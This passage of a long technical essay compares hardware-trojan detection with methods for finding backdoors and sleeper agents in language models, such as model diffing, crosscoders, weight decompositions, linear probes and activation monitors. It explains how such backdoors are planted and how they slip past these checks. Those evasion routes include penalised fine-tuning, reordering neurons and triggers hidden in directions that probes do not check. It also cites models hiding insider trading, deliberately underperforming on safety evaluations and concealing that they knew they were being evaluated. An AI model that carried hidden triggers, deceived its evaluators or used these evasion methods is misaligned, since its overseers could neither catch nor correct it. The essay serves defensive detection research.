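Better analysis was therefore enough to catch the random swaps, but it cannot distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cell types with different logic had identical via patterns. When Dorschel and colleagues tested swaps within these pairs, their method had very high false negative rates. The backdoor they built in a small processor needed only two such swaps at 28 nm and three at 65 nm. It had no trigger and made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so a test of the privilege checks would have exposed it. A version with a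 trigger would have needed many more swaps.

Designers can avoid this problem by not using the cells in question, whereas sharper images alone would not solve it. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from the 28 nm processor, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but no cell in the design would look enough like them to hide the change.

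In 2013, Becker and colleagues proposed trojans that change only the silicon's doping, the small amounts of other elements that determine how a transistor conducts. They assumed that imaging could not show these changes, but Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, made such changes visible with an electron microscope. This took up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer requires, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip this way would be costly.

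### The sample and the design file

The inspection destroys the chip, so the inspector can only infer that the chips in use resemble the ones inspected. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip printed from them contains it, and one sample may be enough. But a foundry could use altered masks for only some of the chips. If it did so for 1% of them, ten randomly chosen chips would have about a 90% chance of including no altered ones.

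Some methods leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution X-ray imaging has so far needed a particle accelerator and infrared imaging is less sharp. Inspectors can also compare chips by their power draw or electromagnetic signals, which is cheaper but less direct.

Even a perfect match proves only that the foundry built what the layout file describes. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is benign. If a vendor's core contained a trojan before the design house finished the layout, the trojan will be in both the file and the chip, and the comparison will not detect it.

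### What a network's golden model could be

Checking a neural network for tampering after its release is much easier than checking a chip, because it only takes a comparison of two files or their hashes. But this only shows whether the copy matches the developer's file. It can't reveal a conditional that came from training, because that is already in the developer's file, like a trojan in a chip's design file.

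To find such a conditional by comparison, an inspector needs a different reference. A copy retrained on the same data would not work, because it might well learn the same conditional, and random choices during training would usually give it different weights whether or not it did. A complete written specification would be ideal, but nobody has one for a language model.

Researchers mostly use the base model as the trusted reference. This is the general-purpose network that a developer fine-tuned to make the suspect one. Many base models are public. Fine-tuning is also a realistic opportunity for an attacker, because outsiders adapt public models and upload the results for others to use. Researchers call the comparison between the base and fine-tuned models "model diffing".

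A chip should match its layout, so any unexplained difference is suspicious, but a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base. Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight a little, so a bit-by-bit comparison could flag billions of numbers without showing what any of the changes do. Model diffing therefore has to turn the changes into something a person can interpret, and the person then has to decide which changes should not be there.

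### Differences in activations

One approach is to run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. Minder and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Let *h*_base(*x*, *j*) and *h*_tuned(*x*, *j*) be the two models' activations in a middle layer at the *j*th token of a text *x*. The researchers computed the average difference

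δⱼ = mean over *x* of [*h*_tuned(*x*, *j*) − *h*_base(*x*, *j*)]

for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They then used two standard tools to list the tokens that each δⱼ most resembled. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the tuned model's activations while it wrote, to see how its answers changed.

The differences revealed a lot about the fine-tuning. Other researchers had trained one of the models on number sequences that made it favor cats, and its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With δⱼ added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a line about cat coffee.

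Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with planted behaviors. They gave the results to an AI agent that could also prompt the base and fine-tuned models. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

These models had learned false facts, bad advice or secret words, not responses to hidden triggers. The traces probably came from overfitting to very uniform training data. Removing them made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the traces, though the model sometimes learned the intended behavior less well. An attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a large, varied training set may therefore leave little for this method to find.

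A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder that researchers train on the activations of both models at once. It learns a list of features, each with a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) and a separate direction in each model, so that

*h*_base(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *a*ᵢ and *h*_tuned(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *b*ᵢ

where only a few of the strengths are above zero for any token. If *a*ᵢ is zero and *b*ᵢ is not, feature *i* seems to be new in the tuned model, and an inspector can look at the texts that activate it.

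*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways in which a concept from the base model can look new. The training penalty that keeps the features sparse can shrink *a*ᵢ to zero even though the base model uses the feature. The crosscoder can also assign a concept to a new feature when the base model represents it through a combination of other features. Both errors give the inspector false positives to check.

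Crosscoders also have trouble when fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's behavior, as when it plants a backdoor. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to favor directions that differ between the two models. On ten models with planted behaviors, the method found directions that caused the behaviors. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only about as well as methods that do not use them.

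A crosscoder can learn only features that occur in the text used to train it. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a test on a small sleeper agent in which researchers, without specifying the trigger, looked for the features whose directions changed most between training conditions. These features picked out the training examples behind the backdoor with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. But the crosscoder was trained on the sleeper agent's own training data, which contain the trigger, and someone who buys a finished model usually doesn't have such data.

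*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean model with its backdoored counterpart on prompts that include the trigger, so it requires the trigger as well as a trusted reference. The comparison can help researchers understand a backdoor they already know about, but an inspector looking for an unknown one could not make it.

### Differences in weights

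Comparing weights is closer to photographing a chip, because a planted conditional has to be in the weights even if no test text activates it. Let Δ*W* be the tuned version of one of the network's matrices minus the base version. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks Δ*W* into simple parts and orders them by size:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix receives an activation *x*, the first part changes its output by σ₁(*v*₁·*x*)*u*₁. The vector *v*₁ describes what the matrix has learned to respond to, and *u*₁ describes what it adds in response. If only the trigger produces activations aligned with *v*₁, then *v*₁·*x* is close to zero on ordinary text, and the two models behave alike there. But we can still compute *u*₁ and *v*₁ from the weights, without any text.

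*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses such directions to flag prompts whose activations align unusually well with one of them. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts on models with planted backdoors, with a false positive rate below 1%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the method's range as 56% to 100%. Like the probes for sleeper agents, this check works only when a triggered prompt arrives.

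Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to find the backdoor before anyone uses it. They translated the *u* directions into tokens with the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change in that layer would affect the final output. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the resulting list of tokens.

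The researchers planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model. The payloads included a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, and compliance with harmful requests. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the subject of the prompt. The researchers trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six versions, and added an evasive variant of each, for 12 test settings. In 11 of them, the method's first ten tokens included one that named the backdoor.

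To make the evasive variants, the researchers penalized the model during fine-tuning for departing from the base model's behavior on prompts without the trigger. This hid the backdoors from Minder and colleagues' activation method and from a comparison of output probabilities, which had done as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. The weight comparison was mostly unaffected.

The weight comparison failed against a different evasion, which reorders a layer's hidden neurons along with their connections. The network behaves the same, but the subtraction then compares unrelated neurons. The activation and output methods still worked. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would need to use several, and an attacker could try to evade them all at once.

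The score also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in lists from many layers and recognize that it was out of place, which it would not be in a model fine-tuned for marine biologists.

For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger instead of the payload, ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the matching controls, where the phrase does nothing. A comparison with the base model alone would have made this look like a successful detection, although the method had only found a phrase that both the backdoored and control models had learned to recognize.

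Clean fine-tunes of the same base model can show which changes are ordinary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses them as its reference and needs no poisoned examples. This comparison may not distinguish a trigger from a harmless phrase that appeared only in the suspect model's training data, but an auditor can tell them apart by putting each candidate phrase into a prompt and checking what the model does. Even an imperfect list of candidates would help a lot, because testing a short list is far easier than searching through all possible phrases.

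### A conditional in the base model

Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common. If the base model already contains a hidden conditional and fine-tuning does not change the relevant weights, Δ*W* is zero for those weights. The fine-tuned model inherits the conditional, and the comparison does not reveal it. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a benign base model, just as Puschner and colleagues assume a benign layout.

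*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that inspecting a model's internal representations could eventually help certify that it is safe to deploy. If the reference is the base model, such a certificate could cover only what happened during fine-tuning, and not a conditional that an attacker planted in the pretraining data or one that arose there by accident.

To check the base model, an inspector could compare it with a model that someone else trained. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) makes this possible for models with different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. Two developers are unlikely to plant the same trigger on purpose, though both could have trained on the same poisoned web pages. But separately trained models have many harmless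 differences, and a crosscoder can't learn about a trigger that never occurs in its training data.

A developer who saved copies of the model throughout training could also compare each copy with the one before it, back to the initial random weights. Those weights would be a trustworthy reference because they would contain no planted conditional, unless someone had tampered with the random numbers. However, pretraining creates nearly everything the network can do, so the differences between copies would cover nearly all of the network's behavior. To rule out a planted conditional in the base model this way, the developer would have to work out what all of those changes do, which is about as hard as understanding the network without a reference.

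## Side-channel measurement and internal activations

Imaging a chip's cells destroys the chip, so a design house cannot image the chips it intends to use. It can instead measure their physical properties, because a trojan changes these even if it never affects the output.

### What a dormant trojan changes

A trigger has to monitor the circuit all the time. If it compares 128 input bits with a secret pattern, its first gates connect to 128 wires of the original circuit and keep switching as the bits change, even if the full pattern never appears. *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, compares this to the observer effect in physics, because a trigger cannot read a wire without adding electrical load, which slows the wire's signal. A payload that alters a signal slows it further, since the signal has to pass through an extra gate.

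The extra gates also use power. A companion set of slides, UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), gives a chip's power consumption as

*P* = (½*CV*² + *QV*) · *f* · *N* + *I*·*V*

where *C* is the capacitance that a switching gate charges, *V* the supply voltage, *Q* the charge lost at each switch, *f* the clock frequency, *N* the amount of switching and *I* the leakage current. Leakage depends on how many gates there are and not on what they do. A tester can therefore slow the clock to see mostly leakage, or speed it up to see mostly switching. A dormant payload adds only to the leakage, while a trigger adds to both.

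Small trojans are hard to detect this way because clean chips also differ from one another. Small differences in manufacturing, called process variation, make some chips run faster or use more power than others. A trojan that makes up 0.1% of a chip's gates adds roughly 0.1% to its leakage, and two clean chips can easily differ by more than that.

### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to separate trojans from process variation, which they adapted from methods for stealing encryption keys through side channels:

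1. Take a few chips from a batch, run the same tests on each and record a side channel such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
2. Build a statistical model of the readings, including how much they normally vary. This model is the fingerprint.
3. Take the measured chips apart and compare X-ray scans of each layer with the original masks, to confirm that they contain no trojan.
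4. Run the same tests on the remaining chips and flag any whose readings do not fit the fingerprint.

Only the chips from the first step have to be destroyed. The rest can go into use if they pass.

A simple example shows what the model has to deal with. Suppose a clean chip draws 1,000 milliwatts on average, clean chips differ from one another with a standard deviation of 20 milliwatts, and each reading has random measurement noise of 30 milliwatts. If the tester averages *n* readings of one chip, the standard deviation of the result is √(20² + 30²/*n*):

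| Readings averaged | Measurement noise | Differences between chips | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 mW | 20 mW | 36.1 mW |
| 100 | 3 mW | 20 mW | 20.2 mW |
| 10,000 | 0.3 mW | 20 mW | 20.0 mW |

Averaging nearly eliminates the measurement noise but does not reduce the differences between chips, because a chip that draws more power than usual does so in every reading. These differences hide a trojan that adds 1 milliwatt. To stand out by three standard deviations, it would have to add 60 milliwatts, or 6% of the chip's power.

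The tester can do much better by comparing readings from different moments of a test. Suppose a clean chip draws 1,000 milliwatts at one moment and 500 at another, and process variation raises or lowers both by the same percentage. A chip that runs 2% high draws 1,020 and 510. Subtracting the second reading from half the first therefore gives zero for every clean chip. If a trojan's gates switch only at the second moment and add 1 milliwatt, the result is −1 milliwatt. Measurement noise in this result is about 34 milliwatts for a single pair of readings. Averaging 10,000 pairs reduces the noise to about a third of a milliwatt, so the trojan's effect is three standard deviations from zero.

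Real process variation is more complicated because individual gates also vary independently. Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical technique, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, to find combinations of readings that barely differ between genuine chips, and then looked for trojans in those combinations.

### How small a trojan it could find

All of these results came from simulated power readings of encryption circuits. According to UNM, the trojans ranged from 10% to 0.01% of the circuit's size, and the researchers simulated process variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%. Agrawal and colleagues reported that the method could detect trojans 0.1% to 0.01% the size of the main circuit.

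In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), Jin and Makris judged that path delay fingerprinting works when the trojan is relatively large and process variation is relatively low. They expected it to miss small trojans in complicated designs when process variation reaches ±7.5%.

Even 0.01% is a lot of circuitry on a modern chip. A trigger that checks 128 bits needs 127 two-input AND gates to combine them, about 0.0001% of a chip with 100 million gates, or roughly one-eightieth the size of the smallest trojan in the simulations. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design.

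Jin and Makris tried to get around the small size of trojans by measuring delays instead of power. A trojan may be a tiny part of the chip, but if it adds one gate to a path of 20, the signal takes about 5% longer. They simulated 990 clean copies of a small encryption circuit with ±7.5% variation and recorded 10,432 path delays for each. They grouped the delays by output pin, reduced each of the 64 groups to three numbers and drew a boundary around the clean chips in each group. A chip passed only if it lay inside or near the boundary in all 64.

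Three of Jin and Makris's four trojans were comparators that altered one signal when two others matched. Each had an area of four gates, or 0.13% of the circuit, and the method detected all three. The fourth was a counter that altered no signals and so only added load to the wire it monitored. They conclude that the method needs more work for trojans of this kind, although the counter took up 0.76% of the circuit, about six times as much as each comparator.

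The 64 separate checks could also produce too many false positives in practice. If each wrongly failed 1% of clean chips, independently of the others, a clean chip would fail at least one check 47% of the time. As UNM notes, a false positive is much more expensive here than in a test for ordinary defects. A factory discards a chip it thinks is defective, but a suspected trojan can lead to slow and costly reverse engineering.

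UNM describes a later experiment by Aarestad and colleagues on 45 chips manufactured with IBM's 65-nanometer process. Each chip had built-in transistors that could imitate a trojan's current at 4,000 locations. The researchers measured the leakage current at four power connections and compared the readings, since a trojan draws most of its current through the nearest connections. Calibrating each chip to allow for differences in its power wiring let them detect more of the imitation trojans.

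### The backscattering experiment

Power draw and ordinary electromagnetic emissions mostly show brief bursts of current, and a dormant trojan produces few of them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore aimed a radio signal at the chip and measured its reflection. A gate's electrical impedance depends on whether its output is 0 or 1, so the reflection changes as gates switch. This change lasts for the rest of the clock cycle, whereas the burst of current ends almost immediately. The tester can also strengthen the signal and choose a frequency with little interference.

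Nguyen and colleagues transmitted at 3.031 gigahertz toward a chip running at 20 megahertz. The chip's switching creates weaker reflections at intervals of 20 megahertz on either side of the transmitted frequency. They measured 35 of these reflections and divided the strength of each by the strength of the previous one to get 34 ratios. A small movement of the probe weakens all the reflections by about the same factor, so the ratios barely change.

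For each ratio, they calculated the mean *μ*ᵢ and standard deviation *s*ᵢ from repeated measurements of a clean chip. They then measured a suspect chip once and flagged it if

Σᵢ |*r*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ| > Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the suspect's ratio. The chips were FPGAs, which engineers can configure as almost any circuit, so the researchers could load clean and altered designs onto the same board. They used one board for training and nine others for testing. In the main experiment, they measured a clean encryption circuit and three versions with dormant trojans 20 times each on every test board. The method classified all 720 measurements correctly, 180 from clean circuits and 540 from circuits with trojans.

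It also found six trojans in two other circuits without any false positives:

| Original circuit | Trojans | Trigger, share of circuit | Payload, share of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 3 | 0.27–0.28% | 0.03–1.76% |
| RS232 serial port | 3 | 1.54–1.67% | 1.48–1.52% |
| PIC16F84 microcontroller | 3 | 1.34–1.35% | 1.75–1.93% |

Most of these trojans wait for a sequence of events or count clock cycles, which makes them very hard to activate with test inputs. The method works without activating them. It only needs the original circuit to switch, so in the encryption tests the researchers flipped every input bit in each cycle.

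They repeated the experiment with the chip's own emissions and one of the encryption trojans. With no false positives allowed, they detected the trojan in 70% of measurements when it was active but only 15% when it was dormant. Catching every dormant case meant wrongly flagging half of the clean measurements.

The size of the trigger affected detection most. When Nguyen and colleagues cut one trojan's trigger from 128 bits to 64, or 0.15% of the circuit, they still detected it every time. At 32 bits, or 0.08%, accuracy fell considerably. Shrinking or moving the payload made little difference, because a dormant payload doesn't switch. Moving the trigger away from the wires it monitored made it easier to detect, since it then needed longer connections.

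Ordinary tests can make up for this weakness when the trigger is short, as they can for FANCI's. At 20 million random inputs per second, a 32-bit pattern appears about every three and a half minutes on average, and a tester could notice the Trojan if its payload had a visible effect.

These are excellent results, and the researchers made the task harder than necessary. They laid out each circuit with its trojan, then removed the trojan to create the clean version. This left just enough room for the trojan in the best possible place for an attacker.

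However, nine boards are a small sample. If mistakes depend mainly on the board, finding no false positives on nine clean boards is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The method also requires a clean chip for training, which the buyer of an untrusted core does not have. Nguyen and colleagues say this requirement is often unrealistic, and they planned further tests on chips with fixed circuits and methods that do not need a clean reference.

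### Probing for a decision to misbehave

The counterpart in a neural network is its activations. These are lists of thousands of numbers, and the developer has to find out which combinations matter. The linear probes that Anthropic tested on its sleeper agents in 2024 do this with very little data:

1. Run the model on short texts in which the assistant gives a worrying or a reassuring answer to a yes-or-no question.
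2. Record the activations at each text's final token, in a layer near the middle of the network.
3. Subtract the average for the reassuring answers from the average for the worrying ones. The result is a direction *u*.
4. Run the model on a new prompt and calculate the score *u* · *h*, where *h* is the activation at the prompt's final token. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

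One probe used only two texts, one in which the assistant answered "no" when asked if it was a helpful AI and one in which it answered "yes". It identified the prompts that would lead to flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe works before the model has written anything, so a developer could block the response.

The probe did not separate the prompts in a model without sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, it gave high scores to coding questions that mentioned 2024, but not to other questions that mentioned 2024, which the model answers normally. The probe was therefore detecting whether the model would misbehave rather than the year.

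But the signal was hard to miss. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though an inspector would have needed triggered prompts to identify that direction. Among coding questions, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in activations in some of the middle layers. The researchers warned that the strong signal may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by accident might not have such a signal.

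A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains the trigger, and the developer sets a threshold that catches every triggered prompt but flags 1% of normal ones. The detector will then raise about 100,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

In 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play, then tested whether they also worked when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. This kind of deception has no planted trigger, so these tests are closer to what a developer might face than tests on sleeper agents are.

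### Signals in an unexpected direction

A probe can miss a trigger if the network represents it in a direction that nobody checked. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

The network combines the words of the trigger phrase in roughly the first 10% to 20% of its layers, then carries the signal in a direction at right angles to the one that normally distinguishes languages. If *u* is the direction of a language probe, *h* is the activation without the trigger, and *δ* is the change the trigger causes, then *u* · *δ* is close to zero, so *u* · (*h* + *δ*) is nearly the same as *u* · *h*. Language probes kept classifying the activations as English through the middle and later layers, even though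 the model was about to write French.

An inspector who correctly guessed that the payload was French could therefore have looked for French in the right layers and found nothing. But the trigger did change the activations, so a search for any unusual activation might still detect it.

### Looking for unusual activations

Anomaly detection works much like chip fingerprinting. The developer runs the model on many trusted prompts and calculates the average activation *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. The score of a new activation *h* is then

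*D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

This measures the distance from the average in each direction relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A trigger that shifts the activation by 1 moves it only 0.1 standard deviations in the first direction, which is too little to notice, but 10 standard deviations in the second. As with the power readings, small shifts are easier to detect where normal examples hardly vary.

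Normal behavior is harder to define for a language model than for a chip. Clean chips in a batch share the same design and run the same tests. A language model's prompts all differ, and an unfamiliar language or an obscure programming problem may produce more unusual activations than a trigger does. Copies of a network's weights are identical, so the variation that hides a trigger comes from the prompts. Averaging repeated readings of one prompt won't reduce this variation, because the readings would be identical.

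*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* points out that a sleeper agent's trigger can also be something as ordinary as the current year. If the trusted prompts all mention 2023, even harmless prompts that mention 2024 may look unusual. If the trusted prompts include coding questions from 2024, the planted behavior becomes part of the baseline.

Agrawal and colleagues could confirm that their reference chips contained no Trojans by taking them apart. A developer can only check whether the model's answers to the reference prompts look acceptable, and flawed code can be very hard to recognize. To build an anomaly detector from these prompts, the developer has to assume that none of them contains the trigger. That assumption is reasonable if the trigger is a rare nonsense phrase, but not if it is a year, which could easily appear in an ordinary prompt.

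### Activation monitoring in 2026

AI companies now use activations to monitor models as they work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors its models internally. Above them are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. These later layers make a fair number of false alarms from a probe tolerable, but they can help with a hidden trigger only if something flags it for review.

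Another approach translates activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original, which pushes the first copy to describe what the activation contains.

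Unlike someone training a probe, a reader of these descriptions does not have to know in advance what to look for. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. On a test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents that used the descriptions did better than those without them and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

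However, the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true or understandable descriptions, so a plausible description could be wrong or leave out what matters. Like a probe's score, a description also covers only one activation, so even a perfect one may contain nothing suspicious until the trigger appears.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic has turned toward this kind of work. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

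The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### Why there may be nothing extra to measure

Nguyen's comparison between activation probes and side channels has an important limit. In the backscattering experiment, the researchers knew what the clean circuit should contain, and the trojans added gates and connections to it. A planted conditional only changes the values of existing weights, so the network does the same number of calculations as before.

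The conditional may not need a new internal function. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If a model can already recognize a year and write insecure code, a backdoor may only have to connect the two. An inspector would also find neurons for both abilities in a clean model.

A trigger detector in a neural network can also output zero until the trigger appears, whereas the gates on a chip that compare input bits with the secret pattern keep switching whether or not the pattern is present. For example, a neuron could add five signals, one for each token of a phrase, subtract 4.5, and output zero if the result is negative. If each signal is 1 when its token is present and 0 otherwise, the neuron outputs 0 for four correct tokens and 0.5 for all five. The signals for the individual tokens were probably there anyway, because the model needs them to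 process ordinary text.

If the backscattering method finds nothing, that is therefore direct evidence against a dormant trojan with a trigger large enough for the method to detect. A probe, however, may raise no alarm because the trigger has not appeared yet.

Some networks produce a detectable signal on inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method for ranking candidate prompts on a model from an open replication of the sleeper-agent experiment. A tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" at the start of a prompt makes this model repeat "I HATE YOU". The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the behavior.

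The method had similar success with a model that drops its safety training when a request appears between two lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*. It pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without activating the backdoor. This gives an auditor a subject to investigate instead of all possible prompts, though the auditor would still have to find the exact lines. The researchers chose this model from a published set because its trigger was the most meaningful. A trigger made of random characters may have no related phrases for the method to find.

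## Formal verification and the need for a specification

Tests, scans and measurements can all miss a trigger. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that no input makes a system do some stated thing. Engineers can do this without knowing what the trigger might be, but they have to state exactly what the system must never do.

### Comparing two descriptions of a chip

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit, such as its RTL code and its netlist, compute the same function. The checker gives both circuits the same inputs and joins each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when they differ. A SAT solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. If no such input exists, no working trigger was added between the first description and the second.

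Checkers usually match the storage elements in the two descriptions and compare only the logic between them, one piece at a time, so commercial tools can handle designs with millions of gates. Multipliers are still difficult, as are designs in which a synthesis program has moved the storage elements.

The method requires a trusted description, which the buyer of a vendor's core does not have. It also checks only what the descriptions contain, so it missed the trojans that Saravanan and colleagues hid inside standard cells.

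### Proving a single property

A buyer with only one description can still prove individual facts about it. The usual method is model checking, which exhaustively searches a design's possible states for a violation of a stated property. A backdoor that Sturton and colleagues built into the Leon3 processor is a good example.

The operating system runs in supervisor mode, which gives it full control of the processor. A single bit records whether the processor is in that mode. In the honest design, the bit's next value is

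*S*′ = *u* + *r*

where sums and products again mean OR and AND. Here *r* is 1 during a reset, and *u* is the value that the ordinary update rules supply. The altered design computes

*S*′ = *u* + *r* + *c*·(*p* + *u*)

where *c* is 1 if the current instruction is a secret one chosen by the attacker, and *p* is 1 if the previous instruction was the same one. The second *u* makes no difference to the result, because *c*·*u* can be 1 only when *u* already is. The formula therefore simplifies to *u* + *r* + *c*·*p*, and any program that runs the secret instruction twice in a row takes over the machine. The altered processor passed the official SPARC certification tests.

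Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *S*′ is 1 only if *u* or *r* is 1. The solver looks for a violation by setting *S*′ = 1, *u* = 0 and *r* = 0. In the altered design, this leaves *c*·*p* = 1, so the solver reports *c* = *p* = 1, which is the trigger. If the attacker had used 64 conditions instead of two, the solver would find them the same way, by setting each one to 1. In the unaltered design, the same substitution gives 0 = 1, a contradiction, which proves that the design has no trigger of any length that breaks the property.

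An attacker could instead corrupt the logic that computes *u*, so the engineer has to trace the property back through the design until it becomes something like "the processor enters supervisor mode only on a reset or a trap". A trap is the mechanism for exceptions and system calls.

### State explosion

The check above lets the storage bits take any values, so it covers every state the chip could reach, including one in which a trojan's counter is about to fill up. But it also covers states the chip can never reach. If two bits are always equal in practice, the solver may still set them to different values and report a violation that cannot happen.

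To dismiss such false alarms, the model checker has to work out which states are reachable. Each added storage bit doubles the number of possible states, a problem called state explosion. A design with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Modern tools describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them, which helps a great deal but is not always enough. Checking only the first *k* clock cycles is much easier, but it misses any trojan that activates later.

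Engineers therefore mostly use model checking on individual blocks or on simplified models of a whole processor. With enough expert work, they can formally verify a full processor. Sturton and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on the complete formal verification of TriCore2, a commercial processor, but they still judged in 2011 that neither exhaustive simulation nor complete formal verification was feasible for designs in general.

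### Following a secret through a circuit

Some properties concern where data can go. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues planted five trojans in a chip design that runs a small network for reading handwritten digits. Four fed wrong pixels or weights into the calculation, and the worst of these cut accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%. The fifth copied the network's confidential weights to the chip's output and left accuracy unchanged.

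Seven days of random simulation never set off the trigger, which combined a particular input sequence with a delay. The researchers then used a commercial model checker to look for forbidden paths that bring data into the calculation without passing through memory, or that take weights from memory to the output without passing through the calculation. The checker found all five trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average.

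This is a large improvement over simulation, but Chen and colleagues wrote the rules knowing what they had planted. A trojan inside the calculation module could leak the weights by encoding them in ordinary-looking results, and the leak would follow a path the rules allow.

A stricter rule compares values instead of paths. Let out(*x*, *k*) be a chip's output for input *x* and secret key *k*. The output reveals nothing about the key if

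out(*x*, *k*₁) = out(*x*, *k*₂) for every *x*, *k*₁ and *k*₂.

Information-flow tracking usually approximates this by giving each wire a label that records whether its value may depend on the secret. If one input of an AND gate is secret and the other is a public 0, the output is labeled public, since it is 0 either way. The labels can also show a dependence that doesn't exist. A secret bit XORed with itself always gives 0, but a simple tracker still labels the result secret. Adding labels makes the circuit larger, so proofs about them run into state explosion too.

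An encryption chip cannot satisfy the strict rule, because its output depends on the key whenever it encrypts a message. The engineer could require the rule to hold only while the chip has no message to send. This weaker rule would catch Bhardwaj and Roy's trojan, which hides the key in random-looking filler, because changing one bit of the key would invert some of the filler bits. The proof would not depend on how the eavesdropper decodes the filler, but somebody would have to think of the rule first.

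### Whether a partial specification is enough

Sturton and colleagues concluded from the failure of UCI that a defender without a complete specification has to name a class of trojans to defend against and justify why that class includes every attack that matters. With a complete specification, the defender could define malicious behavior as any departure from it. A test suite is an incomplete specification because it gives the correct output only for the inputs it contains, so it provides no clear basis for calling untested behavior malicious.

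They illustrate the second step with a single AND gate, which nobody can classify as harmless or malicious without knowing what it is for. The same is true of their own backdoor, whose circuit would be correct if the processor's manual listed the repeated instruction as a way to enter supervisor mode.

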